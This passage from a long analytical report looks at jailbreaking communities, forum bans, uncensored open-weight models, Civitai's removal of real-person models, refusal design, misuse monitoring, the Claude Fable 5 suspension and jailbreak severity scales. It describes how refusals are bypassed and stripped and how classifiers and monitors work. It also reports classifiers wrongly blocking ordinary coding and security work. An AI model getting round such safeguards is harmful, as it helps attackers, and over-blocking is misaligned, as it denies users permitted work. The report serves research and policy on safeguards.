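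A norm can outlive any single method. Members who believe that others bypass safeguards and that it is right to do so will look for a replacement when a method fails, because the patch changes neither belief. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023 and a reported 229,000 two years later, although OpenAI had updated its models repeatedly in between. That growth is only weak evidence of a stronger norm, because ChatGPT's own audience also grew enormously and a "member" may be somebody who subscribed once and never came back.

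### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned the forum in December 2025. According to PiunikaWeb, members got no warning, and visitors found only a notice that the community had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The notice gave no details of the violation.

Everything beyond the notice is inference. Some people guessed that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb presents this as speculation and gives no evidence for it.

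*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises what a Wired investigation found on Reddit. One user had posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone replied with an altered picture. After Wired contacted Reddit, the company's safety team removed the request and the picture. A spokesperson said that Reddit prohibits intimate images made without consent and had banned the forum where the discussion took place.

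Mwende doesn't name that forum. The date and subject fit r/ChatGPTJailbreak, but the match is a guess. Identifying the forum matters for understanding what users learned from the ban. If Reddit acted because of the pictures, a jailbreak forum that kept such requests out might have survived, but if Reddit objected to jailbreaking itself, no jailbreak forum is safe there.

X changed its terms of service at about the same time. The new terms, which took effect on January 15, 2026, prohibit "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" when people use them to override safety controls. X can close the accounts of users who break the rule. Pliny the Liberator, the best-known advocate of jailbreaking, drew attention to the clause. The clause would have done little about the Grok images spreading on X that winter, because many of the requests for them needed no jailbreak.

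PiunikaWeb describes the two companies' actions and the removal of some projects from the code-sharing site GitHub as "what looks like a coordinated effort", but offers no evidence that the companies consulted each other. X had a separate reason to revise its terms, since a startup was trying to take over the Twitter trademark.

PiunikaWeb reports that after the ban, former members filled up Discord servers and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. It gives no numbers, so we don't know what share of the 229,000 members moved. The ban probably had more effect on people who hadn't joined yet. Someone like Ana, the novelist who found a forum by searching for the wording of a refusal, would no longer find this one.

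### Where the members of banned forums went

None of the studies covered here tracked the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The best available guide is research on forums that Reddit banned earlier, mostly for hatred, harassment or illegal trade.

After Reddit bans a forum, most of its active members keep posting elsewhere on the site. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (Thomas, Riehm and colleagues, 2021) compared active members of eight banned forums with similar users who had never posted in them. Members counted as active if they had made at least ten posts or comments in the previous year. Most of the bans led roughly 4% to 10% of active members to stop posting on Reddit altogether, and frequent posters were more likely to leave. In seven of the eight cases, the members' average activity fell relative to the comparison groups.

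The exception was a forum for selling guns, whose members left Reddit no more often than other users and posted as much as before. Other gun forums were still open, and someone started a similar one on the day of the ban. Jailbreakers are in a similar position because Reddit has many chatbot forums where jokes about refusals are welcome, so former members may have carried on there.

Moving to another forum can still change how people behave. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cites research on two hate forums that Reddit banned in 2015. Many of their users left Reddit, and those who stayed used far less hate speech elsewhere on the site. They may have adapted to forums with different norms, or moderators may have removed what they wrote. The review also covers a milder measure called a quarantine, in which Reddit hides a forum from its search results and shows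 visitors a warning. Quarantines greatly reduced the number of new members but had little effect on existing ones.

Other communities leave the site together. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two that set up their own websites. The communities were r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women and their own looks for their lack of a partner. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. The percentages below are relative to the average before the move.

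| Measure | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | down 55% | down 73% |
| Newcomers per day | 78 fewer | 215 fewer |
| Posts per active user | up 31% | up 123% |
| Toxic share of posts about the group's favourite targets | up 42% | no clear change |

The average in the third row rose because casual members stayed behind, not because the ban made the people who moved post more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked this by tracking users who had the same name on both sites. These users had been unusually active before the move. In the Trump forum they had averaged 127 posts, against 37 for all users. After the move they typically posted less, by about 43% in the Trump community and 31% in the other.

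Whether users became more extreme after migrating varied by community. The rise in toxicity among Trump supporters was large in relative terms but amounted to 0.9 percentage points, and it shrank slowly over the following months. *The Great Ban* (2024) found similarly mixed results in earlier research, with activity mostly falling after a ban while a minority of users became more toxic. A few people move away from extremism. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) reports that after Reddit banned two forums hostile to women, more of their members began posting in a group that helps people leave such movements. Jailbreaking has no such group, and most people who enjoy it would see no need for one.

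These results suggest that jailbreaking lost much of its audience, especially newcomers, when r/ChatGPTJailbreak was banned. They are less useful for judging whether the remaining members became more extreme. Toxic language is a sensible measure of extremism in a political forum, but a jailbreak group could move from rude poems to malware without its language becoming more toxic. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also chose communities whose leaders organised a move to a public website, where researchers could observe them. The average member of a private Discord server may well approve of jailbreaking more strongly than the average Reddit subscriber did, simply because the casual readers didn't follow.

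### When a website closes and demand keeps growing

The closest case involving AI is MrDeepfakes, a website for sexual fakes of celebrities. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its forum for such material, and closed on May 5, 2025, when a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the law that made it a crime to publish such fakes without consent.

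Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two other sites. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much fake material people would have posted there if neither event had happened. They combined other pornographic sections of the same site so that together they matched the fakes section's activity before the events, then compared the combined sections with the fakes section's actual activity afterwards.

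The fakes section of one site got about 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. 4chan's request board got about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for sexual fakes. On the third site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, but two related categories showed no clear change.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved the activity elsewhere, but the increase seems too large for that to be the whole explanation. Over about seven years, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts, or roughly 130 a week, though its recent rate was probably higher. The first site alone gained more than five times that number, and its growth began in March, before either event. Tools for making fakes also improved throughout the year. Comparing these sites with ordinary pornography does little to rule out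 that cause, because better AI wouldn't have increased ordinary pornography in the same way. The study is strong evidence that the two events didn't reduce activity on these sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

A forum ban has to counteract whatever draws people to jailbreaking. If chatbots refused far fewer harmless requests in the year after a ban, fewer people might look for bypasses, and the decline would be wrongly credited to the ban.

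### Copies that outlast the original

After a forum is banned, its members have to find each other again. People who downloaded an uncensored model before it was deleted can keep using the copy on their computer.

The most detailed account of this copying is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers the model-sharing website Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original uncensored models. Other users compressed these to run on ordinary computers and shared 8,164 compressed versions, an average of 2.4 per original.

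The people who produce originals are mostly not the ones who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of it. One of the three takes requests from the public and has dealt with about 3,000 discussions. 10a Labs therefore thinks a host could affect the supply most by focusing on the repackagers.

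One of the three accounts, which had published 936 repackaged models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says copies of the models remain available elsewhere but doesn't count them, which would be the best test of its claim. Removing another of the three would also take down many ordinary models, since they make up most of the more than 26,000 that account has converted. Much of the work is automatic, so a replacement could probably take over quickly.

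Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of how a model works inside. In November 2025 a free tool reduced the job to one command. Before then, people had published about 89 new originals a month. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. The tool can't explain the whole increase, because it accounted for a little over half of the new originals, and the rest, about 155 a month, were still well above the earlier rate. But a fifth of all originals carry no information about how they were made, so the tool's real share may be higher.

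A tool that makes uncensored models easier to produce also doesn't necessarily increase their use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed a quarter of them as openly malicious. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the tool existed. The increase coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command. Ollama appears in 43% of the applications' instructions, while downloading directly from Hugging Face appears in only 14%. People seem to use the models that are easy to install, much as forum members use the bypass listed first.

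### Why one count is three times another

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 11,598 uncensored models on the same website, more than three times as many as 10a Labs did, but the two teams were counting different things.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline count | 3,471 | 11,598 |
| Search method | keywords and known producers, then an AI classifier | links between models and the data or models behind them |
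| Compressed copies | separate count (8,164) | included |
| Blends of several models | separate count (547) | included |
| Models that never had safeguards | left out | included |
| Check by hand | none | 84 models, all correct |

If 10a Labs had combined its originals, compressed copies and blends, its total would have been 12,182, close to Lin and colleagues' figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies used different search methods and Lin and colleagues included an extra category.

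That extra category makes the numbers sound much more alarming. The most popular model on the list, with more than 19 million downloads, is an early release from the French company Mistral. It never had built-in moderation, so it isn't uncensored in the sense that somebody removed its refusals, and most of its users presumably had ordinary purposes.

The better number for judging how many people are removing safeguards is 3,471, although it counts model pages rather than people and may include near-duplicates. The larger totals are more relevant to how hard the models would be to delete, since every copy would have to be found. Lin and colleagues also found that 33% of the models they studied had spread to at least one of five other hosting platforms.

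Models labeled "uncensored" can still refuse unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a third count, of 8,608 models, whose author tested such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Many uncensored models are also small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them light enough to run on a laptop but much less capable than the best hosted models.

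### Paying for a model without refusals

People who don't want to install anything can rent an uncensored model. Sophos found one such subscription service on a hacking forum in August 2026. Its advertisement listed prices from $35 to $75 a month, while its website listed $22 to about $47. Markovic reports that Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. The service supplied code, which Sophos didn't run.

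The seller claimed to have built the model. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, the product is more durable than resold jailbroken access to ChatGPT or Claude, because no developer can patch it. Customers would be paying mainly for convenience, since uncensored versions of Qwen are free.

Some of these businesses operate openly. Venice.ai, which also sells access to mainstream models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer. Volunteers repackaged it 73 times, and they repackage hobbyists' models in the same way. Lin and colleagues mention an erotic role-play service that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

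People who pay for a model that doesn't refuse requests play little part in how bypassing becomes normal. They have nothing to bypass, so they don't need a forum's approval or help. They may still think what they are doing is wrong. But a community that tried to discourage jailbreaking would have no contact with them, while their payment processor would.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

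Pressure from payment companies led to the largest known removal of this kind, on Civitai, a website where people share image models and add-on files for depicting particular people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding 34,439 models there tagged "celebrity". People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and a single user had uploaded 975 of them.

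In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in America and Europe. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the new policy meant removing all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study.

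Users began organising on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai hinted at changes, and the site then gave uploaders a short period before deleting anything. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users saved about 5,000 of the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. That is around 15% of the number Hawkins and his colleagues had counted. The copies broke Hugging Face's own rules, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some violating models stayed available after removals.

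Other copies ended up on a public archive for models that hosts have deleted. Cui and colleagues followed links from 4chan in early 2026 and found that nearly all the sexual models people shared there came from this archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the models at least once, and all of those could still be downloaded through other links. The 63% figure doesn't measure how often deleted models survive, because the researchers started from models that people were still sharing and would have missed any that had vanished completely.

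Medeiros and colleagues cite Civitai's policy as proof that hosting services can act effectively and that researchers can measure the result, but their own measurement is weak. Mentions of models, guides and other resources in the 4chan threads rose briefly in July and August 2025, perhaps because people were replacing what they had lost. But the data begin on June 9, after the ban, so the researchers can't compare the threads before and after it. One user's complaint is more informative than these counts. He wrote that people had been making models privately since the ban and that he couldn't find the ones he wanted.

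Civitai's ban therefore succeeded in emptying the main public catalogue, and only a minority of the models are known to have reappeared together elsewhere. It is unknown whether people made fewer fakes as a result. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban also couldn't remove the copies from those 15 million downloads. By then, many abusers no longer needed such files. Some newer tools can work from a single photograph, and more than half of the fakes that Cui and colleagues found showed people who weren't famous.

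The ban's main effect may have been to remove signs of approval around the models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* notes that Civitai had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. On a popular website with rankings and download counts, making a model of an actress without her permission looks like an ordinary hobby. The same file is just as usable in an archive of deleted material, but a newcomer can tell that other sites removed it.

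### Safeguards that don't rely on users' goodwill

One way to judge how much a safeguard depends on people's attitudes is to ask who has to be willing to defeat it.

| Safeguard | How people defeat it | Who has to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a hosted model | a bypass that still works | each user who wants the answer |
| Refusals in a downloadable model | removing them once and sharing the result | one producer, then anyone who downloads it |
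| Dangerous material left out of a downloadable model's training | finding the material and training the model on it | one producer with more skill, data and money |
| The same omission in a hosted model | supplying the missing knowledge in the conversation | a user who already has much of it |

Norms matter most in the first row. Each user of a hosted chatbot has to decide whether to try a bypass, so if fewer people think it acceptable, fewer will try. In the second row, persuasion works only if nearly every producer stops. If 1,000 of the 1,055 producers that 10a Labs counted stopped, the other 55 could still supply everyone. Just 22 accounts had made 31% of the originals.

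Leaving material out of the training data doesn't depend on users respecting the rules, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this can protect downloadable models more robustly than other methods, but it describes the protection of such models in general as immature.

How well filtering training data works probably depends on the subject. If a developer removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before making a model available for download, the model might still be good at hacking, because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which the developer would want to keep. Filtering should work better for specific facts that a model can't easily work out for itself, such as the details of a laboratory procedure.

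Users can also train a model on the material its developers filtered out. The developers of Wan, a downloadable video model, reported filtering inappropriate content out of its training data. Users later trained it on sexual material, and Cui and colleagues traced 66.5% of the fake videos on 4chan's request board to Wan. Pornography is very easy to find and hacking guides are fairly easy to find, but good instructions for making a biological weapon are much scarcer, so a filter on those should be harder to undo.

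## What developers can say and do

A hosted model's refusals are more likely to hold if most users don't try to get around them. Developers can discourage such attempts through what they tell users and how they treat them. None of the studies covered here measured whether this reduced jailbreaking, so the best evidence comes from other settings, ratings of single replies, and public reactions.

### How to word a refusal

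A user can learn from the wording of a refusal what the rule is, whether the developer suspects her of something, and what she can still get. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people disliked flat refusals most and much preferred partial answers. When Ana, the novelist, asked for her poisoning scene, the chatbot could have written the dinner, left out how to make the poison, and told her it had done so. She never wanted a recipe, so she would have had no reason to look for a forum.

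Two developers have turned versions of this into policy. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allow instead of choosing between full help and a refusal. When a request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic switches to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and lets the user see the switch. A user with a basic question about proteins loses almost nothing when the older model answers, but someone who needs Fable 5's greater ability still has a motive to get around the block.

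If a chatbot's refusal names the exact detail that triggered a safeguard, an attacker learns what to disguise next time. A developer can reduce this risk by explaining the general rule, for example that the chatbot doesn't give instructions for making poisons, without revealing what triggered the classifier.

### Posting the rules in advance

Developers can also explain their rules before anyone breaks them. The best test of this comes from r/science, a Reddit forum for discussing research, which had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. Its roughly 1,200 volunteer moderators were removing about half of all newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment that Matias ran with the moderators on 2,190 discussions. He published it in full in 2019. Software put a message at the top of some discussions,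 chosen at random, and the moderators arranged not to know which ones had it.

Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reproduces the message, which warned newcomers that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic, and added that "our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion".

Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The message raised this by about eight percentage points and increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* suggests that such reminders make new users more confident that their comments will fit in and that nobody will abuse them. The table applies these averages to discussions that would otherwise have received 1,000 comments from newcomers.

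| | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from newcomers | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Comments within the rules | 525 | about 1,035 |
| Comments for moderators to remove | 475 | about 665 |

The moderators probably had more comments to remove, even though a larger share followed the rules. Matias also couldn't tell whether the message changed how people behaved or only who decided to comment. If 73% of the 700 extra comments complied, that would account for the whole improvement even if no rule-breakers changed their behavior. A forum benefits from careful newcomers either way, but a chatbot company that attracted more careful customers would still have as many people asking its chatbot for malware as before.

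A company's rules also differ from a forum's in other ways. The moderators of r/science were members of the community, and newcomers were about to post in front of its other members. A chatbot user types in private, and the rules come from a company that sells her a service. People are more influenced by norms from groups they feel close to, and few users feel close to a software company. Newcomers to r/science may also have broken rules they didn't know about, but someone who pastes a jailbreak into a chatbot generally knows that the developer objects.

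Posted rules should therefore help most with people who would otherwise accidentally ask for something forbidden. They might also work in general discussion groups about chatbots, which are much more like r/science than a chatbot is. Volunteers there could post a rule against sharing bypasses, along with advice on reporting a mistaken refusal.

Even on social media, a message about norms may do little without moderators behind it. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people who were about to enter an imitation newsfeed. One message drew attention to what others do and another to what others approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts, although the message about what others do increased engagement with fairly harmless ones. The results may differ from those on r/science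 because newcomers there knew that moderators would delete comments that broke the rules. The two studies also measured different behaviors, reacting to posts and writing comments, and reacting takes less thought.

### Which safeguards users can see

Anthropic's apology in June 2026 for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards shows how badly secrecy can be received. A developer could reveal the rule, when a safeguard has just been triggered, or how the safeguard works, but only the last gives attackers much help.

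In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | developing ransomware | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | testing a network by breaking into it | block, until the company can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models can already find | allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
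| Benign | debugging, or studying how existing malware works | allow, apart from mistakes |

A programmer whose debugging request triggers a fallback can see from the list that the company made a mistake and doesn't suspect her of a crime. A professional network tester can also see that the company considers his work legitimate but blocks it anyway. He may not like that, but it is a more respectable response than a lecture about hacking.

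Some safeguards act only after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, software gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

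If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier is always right, the method would flag 780 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a classifier blocked all of these before the model answered, about 10,000 people would be wrongly refused and could complain, perhaps with a screenshot as evidence. If the conversations were monitored afterwards instead, those people would get their answers, but reviewers would have more conversations to read.

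Monitoring catches misuse only after the harmful answer has gone out, so it is better suited to a hacking campaign that takes weeks than to a request for one dangerous fact. The company also has to examine private conversations, and users who learn of this from somebody else may resent it more than a refusal. If the company closes accounts quietly, readers of a jailbreak forum will see only the people who got away with it. Announcing how many accounts it closed would correct that impression, but readers would also learn how many people had tried.

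### The dilemma of announcing misuse

Hospitals and security teams can prepare for AI-assisted attacks only if they know about them, and the public can't judge a company's safeguards if the company hides their failures. But news that misuse is spreading may persuade some readers that everyone does it. Cialdini and colleagues worried that signs about widespread theft at Petrified Forest National Park would encourage more theft in the same way, though their evidence for this was weak.

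In a typical announcement, Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, and that such attacks have since spread "well beyond state groups" to criminals and hacktivists. This warns hospitals about more kinds of attacker, but it also tells readers of hacking forums that people like them are already doing it. Zhang and colleagues report that the first campaign was disrupted, but they mention no consequences for the later attackers and don't indicate how rare such misuse is. The passage is background in a technical article, so it isn't a fair test of what Anthropic would tell ordinary users, but journalists and forum members can repeat it anywhere.

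A company can avoid some of this problem by stating how common the misuse is and what people think of it in the same message. Suppose that a developer has 50 million accounts and closes 10,000 of them in a month for trying to get malware, twice as many as the month before. In a survey, 90% of its users say that using the chatbot this way is wrong. All three of these announcements would be true:

| Announcement | What a reader would probably conclude |
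|---|---|
| We closed 10,000 accounts for seeking malware, twice last month's number | many people do this, and more are joining them |
| We caught one account in 5,000 seeking malware | few people do this |
| We caught one account in 5,000 seeking malware and closed it, and nine in ten of our users say this is wrong | few people do this, most disapprove, and the company acts |

The third version combines a descriptive norm with an injunctive one. It still gives the public a figure to compare with next month's. An honest company would have to add that the figure counts only the people it caught, and would also have to mention the doubling if outsiders needed to know about it.

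Companies can easily choose the wrong comparison group when they report how few users try to get past refusals. In the British survey, three-quarters of weekly users had never tried, but most users had never met a refusal, and most of those who had did try. A company could truthfully publish the first figure, but it would mislead a refused user into believing that hardly anyone pushes back. It would also discourage people from rewording harmless requests, even though doing so does no damage. Such figures make more sense for serious misuse, which is rarer and more widely condemned. Where misuse is common, a company would do better to explain why the rule exists and avoid implying that few people break it.

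Members of a jailbreak forum may not care what 50 million strangers think, because their reference network is the forum. Some may enjoy being one in 5,000. The message is more likely to influence someone like Ana before she has read the replies to her first jailbreak post.

A company can also share different information with different audiences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, distinguishes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and warns against conflating them. Other developers need the technical details of a bypass to fix it, and a government may need to hear about a serious attack within hours. The public doesn't need the technical details, but if it receives only reassuring totals, it has to trust the company that compiled them.

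Independent tests are a partial remedy, and they can show how weak a safeguard is without implying that many people exploit it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the safety organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Customers and regulators can use such figures, but so can an attacker deciding which model to try first.

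### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

One bypass led to a much bigger public dispute than any forum post had. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

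After the US government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his own access stopped at 9:59 that evening.

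The government and Anthropic then gave the public very different accounts. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, wrote on X that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that it didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

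Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report of a further motive for the order. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, the public argument about how serious the bypass was covered only some of the reasons for the order.

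After two weeks of tests, Anthropic concluded that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. This supports the company's claim that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But in its first statement, which Willison reproduced, the company mentioned only that minor, previously known flaws had been identified. The exploit code appeared only in the later account, so the first statement made the bypass seem a little more harmless than it was.

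Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop a reworded version or a different bypass. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

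Anthropic acknowledged that its fix, the new classifier, would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers with no interest in jailbreaks had lost the model for over two weeks and got back a more annoying one, because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor.

A user could reasonably blame the suspension on Anthropic, the government or the people who look for bypasses. Blaming the people who look for bypasses would hurt the reputation of jailbreaking, and the suspension gave at least one prominent jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, a reason to withhold a technique. A user who blamed the government or the company might take safeguards less seriously. No survey covered here asked users whom they blamed.

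In August, the White House finalised voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Anthropic had already promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. Testing before launch would let the two sides argue about a bypass with less publicity and before millions of people depend on the model.

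### How developers correct false positives

When a developer corrects mistaken refusals quickly, forum users lose their best examples. But if it fixes only the refusals that people mock on X, users learn that mocking a refusal gets it fixed. A simple way to report a mistaken refusal would give Ana something else to do with her screenshot, as long as she hears back and the chatbot later answers such requests.

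Even people who write about safeguards for a living run into these mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how a classifier switched its author from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking for research on jailbreaks. It also reports that many security professionals complained that the classifiers were obstructing legitimate defensive work. Such people understand why a developer might want a large safety margin, so their frustration is harder to dismiss than the frustration of someone who objects to every limit.

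Developers can narrow a safety margin once they have better classifiers, as Anthropic did for biology in August. Widening one, as Anthropic did for coding in July, loses them goodwill, so they have to decide how much goodwill to give up for a patch. Suppose a new classifier stops 99 of 100 attempts to use a bypass but wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of ten million coding requests. That is 50,000 more false positives, or about 505 for each attempt it stops. If the bypass gives attackers only what they could get from a weaker public model, blocking those 50,000 requests prevents very little harm.

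Publishing how often a model makes mistakes would help users put screenshots of them in perspective. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. A developer can't get a good score just by making its model refuse everything. But a model might do well on the test questions and badly on what programmers or nurses actually ask, so the index can't replace counting the mistakes that users report.

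### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon bypass was. Anthropic has therefore worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a four-part scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

| Part | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | other tools do as well | it speeds up even experts |
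| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | a single flaw | many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | skilled prompting and many retries | it works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

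The sum of the four scores sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Developers can raise the final level if the sum underestimates the danger, for example when they have no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as CJS-0.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have scored highly. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

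Because the score includes discoverability, it rises as a jailbreak spreads among users. Suppose that all four parts run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and that a jailbreak scores 2 on every part except discoverability. While only a trusted reporter knows it, discoverability is 0 and the total is 6. If somebody posts it on a public forum, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 10, even though the model hasn't changed and the jailbreak is no more powerful. The jailbreak is now more urgent to fix because many more people can find and use it.

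It measures only availability, though. A jailbreak on a public page that nobody visits gets the full score, while one shared among thousands of members of a closed Discord server might get less. The score also doesn't reflect whether those people think using the jailbreak is acceptable.

The rule also gives researchers who think the company is reacting too slowly a reason to publish a jailbreak, because publishing can raise its score, while reporting it in confidence keeps the score down. Developers could avoid this by estimating how discoverable a jailbreak will be in a month, since others may find it independently.

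An older scoring system, used by the jailbreak bounty programme 0DIN, does not have this problem. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10, according to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The number of models and companies affected counts for 40% of the score, and the range of subjects and the danger of the answers count for 30% each. A jailbreak gets the same score before and after somebody posts it. This is fairer to the finder, whose reward doesn't depend on whether other people share the jailbreak, but less useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

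Resilient Cyber welcomes the new scale but doubts that severity scores are enough. The software industry has scored flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the US government recently stopped basing its repair deadlines on those scores because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is also much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers. The article adds that AI companies shouldn't own a scale that rates their own products. Its author has an interest in saying so because he helped found a rival scoring project, but the objection is sound. For example, by Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, so it would score at or near zero on the company's own scale.

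The work has since moved to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In November 2026 it proposed a rating system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This makes the ratings less dependent on one company, but the Forum's members are still the companies whose models people jailbreak.

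### Where people can take a bypass

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it within minutes and may have admirers the same day. Whether a developer can offer anything as attractive depends on what that person wants. The 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted fun and credit, and sometimes a job.

| Option | Who can use it | What the person gets | Can the person publish? |
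|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | anyone | attention and credit | yes, at once |
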